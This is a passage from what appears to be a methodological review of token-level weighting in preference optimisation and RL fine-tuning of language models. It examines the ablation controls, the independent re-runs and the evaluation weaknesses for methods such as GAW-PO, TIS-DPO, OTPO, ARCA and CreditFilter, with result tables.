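More than half of the gain from selection comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+. The starting model scored 68.8 on it. Training with GAW-PO raised the score to 75.4, while the constant weight lowered it to 62.4 and random weights lowered it to 53.9. Without this benchmark, GAW-PO's average lead over the constant weight would be 1.0 point.

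The HumanEval+ result is also fragile. One variant of GAW-PO groups the dataset's chosen gradients into clusters and averages each cluster separately. With four or eight clusters, the HumanEval+ score stayed at about 75.6, but with two it fell to 63.0, close to the constant-weight control. A small change to the reference gradients shouldn't alter the quality of the token choice that much. Perhaps many answers on this benchmark depend on one behavior, such as how the model formats its code, but the experiments don't test this.

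The random weights are a harsher control than necessary. Their standard deviation is 0.29, while the range allowed for GAW-PO's weights limits their standard deviation to at most 0.23. The random run might have done worse than the constant one partly because its weights were noisier. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would test this.

### Controls for TIS-DPO and ConfPO

The TIS-DPO ablation looks like the most dramatic evidence for token selection. Random weights produced 21 per cent safe answers, compared with 74.9 per cent for equal weights.

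However, Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. Taken literally, this makes a quarter of the weights negative, so training would lower the probability of chosen tokens with negative weights and raise the probability of rejected ones. The model's helpfulness also fell, from 8.0 to 6.5 on the reward model's scale. Such a run shows that bad weights can do great harm, but it's a poor estimate of the effect of harmless random variation.

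The equal-weight run has a different limitation. TIS-DPO's weights can also shift the balance between the two responses, so a gain over equal weights may not come from choosing the right tokens. Giving all chosen tokens one constant weight and all rejected tokens another, each set to the average estimated weight for that group, would isolate the effect of this shift. In the OLMo re-run, normalising the weights within each response removed the imbalance, and TIS-DPO was barely ahead of DPO. But none of the re-run's 11 benchmarks measures safety, where the original gain was largest.

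The random selection that Yoon and colleagues tested for ConfPO is a better-matched control. The loss averages over the selected tokens, so every response has a total weight of 1 regardless of which tokens are selected. Total weight therefore can't explain why random selection did worse, but the size of the selected tokens' gradients still could.

### Total weight and token choice in OTPO

OTPO changes both the total weight of a response and how that weight is divided among its tokens. Li and colleagues vary the two separately in their ablations. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the raw win rate (%).

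| Total weight of each response | Equal weights within the response | Weights from the matching |
|---|---|---|
| Its own length | 48.1 / 51.5 (DPO) | 48.5 / 52.1 |
| The length of the shorter response | 52.6 / 46.4 | 53.4 / 47.6 (OTPO) |

Moving down a column changes only the totals. With equal weights within each response, this raises the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points, lowers the raw win rate by 5.2 points, and makes answers about 17 per cent shorter. Moving across a row changes only the choice of tokens, which adds 0.4 to 0.8 points to the length-controlled win rate and 0.6 to 1.2 points to the raw win rate.

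Matching the totals therefore accounts for about 85 per cent of OTPO's length-controlled gain over DPO. The effect of token choice is positive in all four comparisons, but each time it is small enough to be noise. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A simpler rule, which weights each token by its similarity to the other response as a whole, reached 53.3 per cent, almost the same as OTPO, so the optimal-transport calculation itself seems to add very little.

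### The same question in reinforcement learning

A similar question arises in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution gets one score relative to the others, and standard methods apply that score equally to every token in the solution. A weighting rule redistributes the score among those tokens.

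*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) compared five such rules on mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Under every rule, the weights in each solution added up to 1. The experiments used LoRA, which keeps the original model frozen and trains a small set of added parameters. ARCA weights each token by how much these added parameters change its hidden vector.

| Rule | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Solved in four attempts (%) | Effective share of tokens (%) |
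|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.0 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Low probability | 52.0 | 65.0 | 5.2 |
| Fall in uncertainty after the token | 60.0 | 70.0 | 7.3 |
| Change from the reference model | 56.5 | 67.0 | 5.5 |
| ARCA | 59.0 | 68.0 | 33.4 |

The last column is $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is the weight on token $t$. A rule that put equal weight on a twentieth of the tokens and none on the rest would score 5 per cent. Equal weights had the best accuracy on single attempts, so this is close to a null result for token weighting. However, ARCA's shortfall of 3 points is only six of the 200 test problems, and the experiment used one seed.

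Lafuente-Mercado argues that null results under LoRA may not apply to full training. LoRA limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so differences in token probability may be too small to show where learning is happening. Normalising such small differences can put nearly all the weight on a few arbitrary tokens. The low effective shares fit this account, but the experiment didn't include full training for comparison.

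*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more positive result. They trained all the parameters of Qwen3-8B-Base and ranked the tokens in each solution by entropy, giving the highest weights to those where the model was most uncertain. For correct solutions, the weight halves with every further 10 per cent of the ranking, down to a minimum. Over three seeds, CreditFilter beat DAPO, a standard method that weights tokens equally, by 7.7 points on the MATH500 test and by 10.5 and 9.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems.

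The controls include the same weights in random or reversed order. The table gives accuracy (%) for single training runs with the same seed.

| Run | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Random order | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed order | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Equal weights with CreditFilter's damping | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

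Randomly reordering the weights preserves both their total and their spread, which makes it a strict control of the kind GAW-PO lacks. CreditFilter beats this control by 2.7 to 8.3 points, which is good evidence that placing weight on uncertain positions helps. On both AIME tests, random ordering removed most of CreditFilter's advantage over DAPO.

The last row is harder to explain. Damping reduces the updates from correct solutions to problems that the model already mostly solves. With damping and equal token weights, the model scored 13.6 points lower on MATH500 than with random weights, and there is no obvious reason why arbitrary weights should help so much. Instability between runs may explain the gap, since DAPO's MATH500 score had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across the three seeds. CreditFilter also trained on about twice as many tokens as DAPO because its solutions were longer,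 but it still scored higher when the number of tokens was equal.

*TIDE* (2026) tests random weights with the same variance as its own, and a rule that favours later tokens. Neither improved on equal weights, which again suggests that uneven weighting isn't enough by itself. Weighting by entropy alone helped somewhat, as did weighting by the distance between two probability distributions, but combining the two worked best.

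In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), slightly lowering the weights of sensitive tokens gave the most stable training, but slightly raising them also improved on the equal-weight method. These results are harder to explain by token importance alone. Since opposite choices both helped, a gain over equal weights can't show that either choice was right. The study also found that the largest shifts in token probability don't reliably indicate whether training should make a token more or less likely.

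These experiments have an advantage over preference learning because a program checks the answers and the model keeps producing new solutions. A rule that finds uncertain steps in mathematics may not find the sentence that made one chat answer more helpful than another.

### Independent re-runs

Huang and colleagues re-ran TI-DPO and OTPO, starting from two versions of Llama-3-8B, while testing their own method, AttentionPO. The table gives win rates (%), which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval.

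| Starting version and test | Start | DPO | TI-DPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval | 9.2 | 22.9 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 9.9 | 38.5 | 10.1 | 46.3 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 51.3 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 37.6 | 54.0 | 38.7 | 52.6 |

OTPO holds up fairly well. It beat DPO in three of the four rows, but its length-controlled lead with the Instruct model was 2.2 points, compared with 5.2 in the original study. Its raw AlpacaEval win rates were lower than DPO's with the base model and about the same with the Instruct model.

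TI-DPO hardly improved on either starting model. This looks more like a training failure than a test of its token weights, especially since TI-DPO came within 0.11 points of DPO on OLMo. Still, neither re-run reproduced TI-DPO's reported advantage. SePO also did worse than DPO when Gu and colleagues tried it on factual questions.

All three re-runs came from teams with a competing method, who had less reason to find the best settings for someone else's. The re-runs are therefore better evidence that a gain depends on the setup than that the original result was wrong.

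### Weaknesses in the evaluations

The evidence on open-ended chat depends heavily on model judges, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be biased. Checking it against human judgements is not simple either, because the correlation between the two experts in their human evaluation was only 0.37.

Methods that write answers of different lengths are hard to compare, even after correcting for length. On the AlpacaEval data above, matching the total weights clearly raises the length-controlled score but clearly lowers the raw one. In OTPO's summarisation test, every summary above a certain length counted as a loss. This may be reasonable for a task that calls for brevity, but it automatically favours a method that shortens its output. OTPO's 8.6-point lead over the best competitor in that test therefore can't be attributed to better token choice alone.

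Few papers repeat their training runs, and the standard errors they report for AlpacaEval reflect only the choice of questions, not the variation between runs. CreditFilter's results across seeds show that this variation can be larger than the effects under study, though CreditFilter uses reinforcement learning, which may be less stable than DPO.

Most of the trained models are also small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. A larger model might learn which tokens matter even with equal weights, so explicit weights would help less. But it might also estimate token importance more accurately, which would make the explicit weights better. The experiments so far don't show which effect is stronger.

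Tuning can produce differences as large as those attributed to token selection. Dong trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on selected tokens. When the share of tokens kept varied from 20 to 80 per cent, the win rate on Arena-Hard ranged from 18.7 to 22.5 per cent. When the share stayed at 40 per cent and β varied from 0.001 to 0.1, the win rate ranged from 17.9 to 22.5 per cent. A weighting method with a well-chosen β can therefore beat a baseline with a poorly chosen one by several points, even if its choice of tokens contributes nothing.
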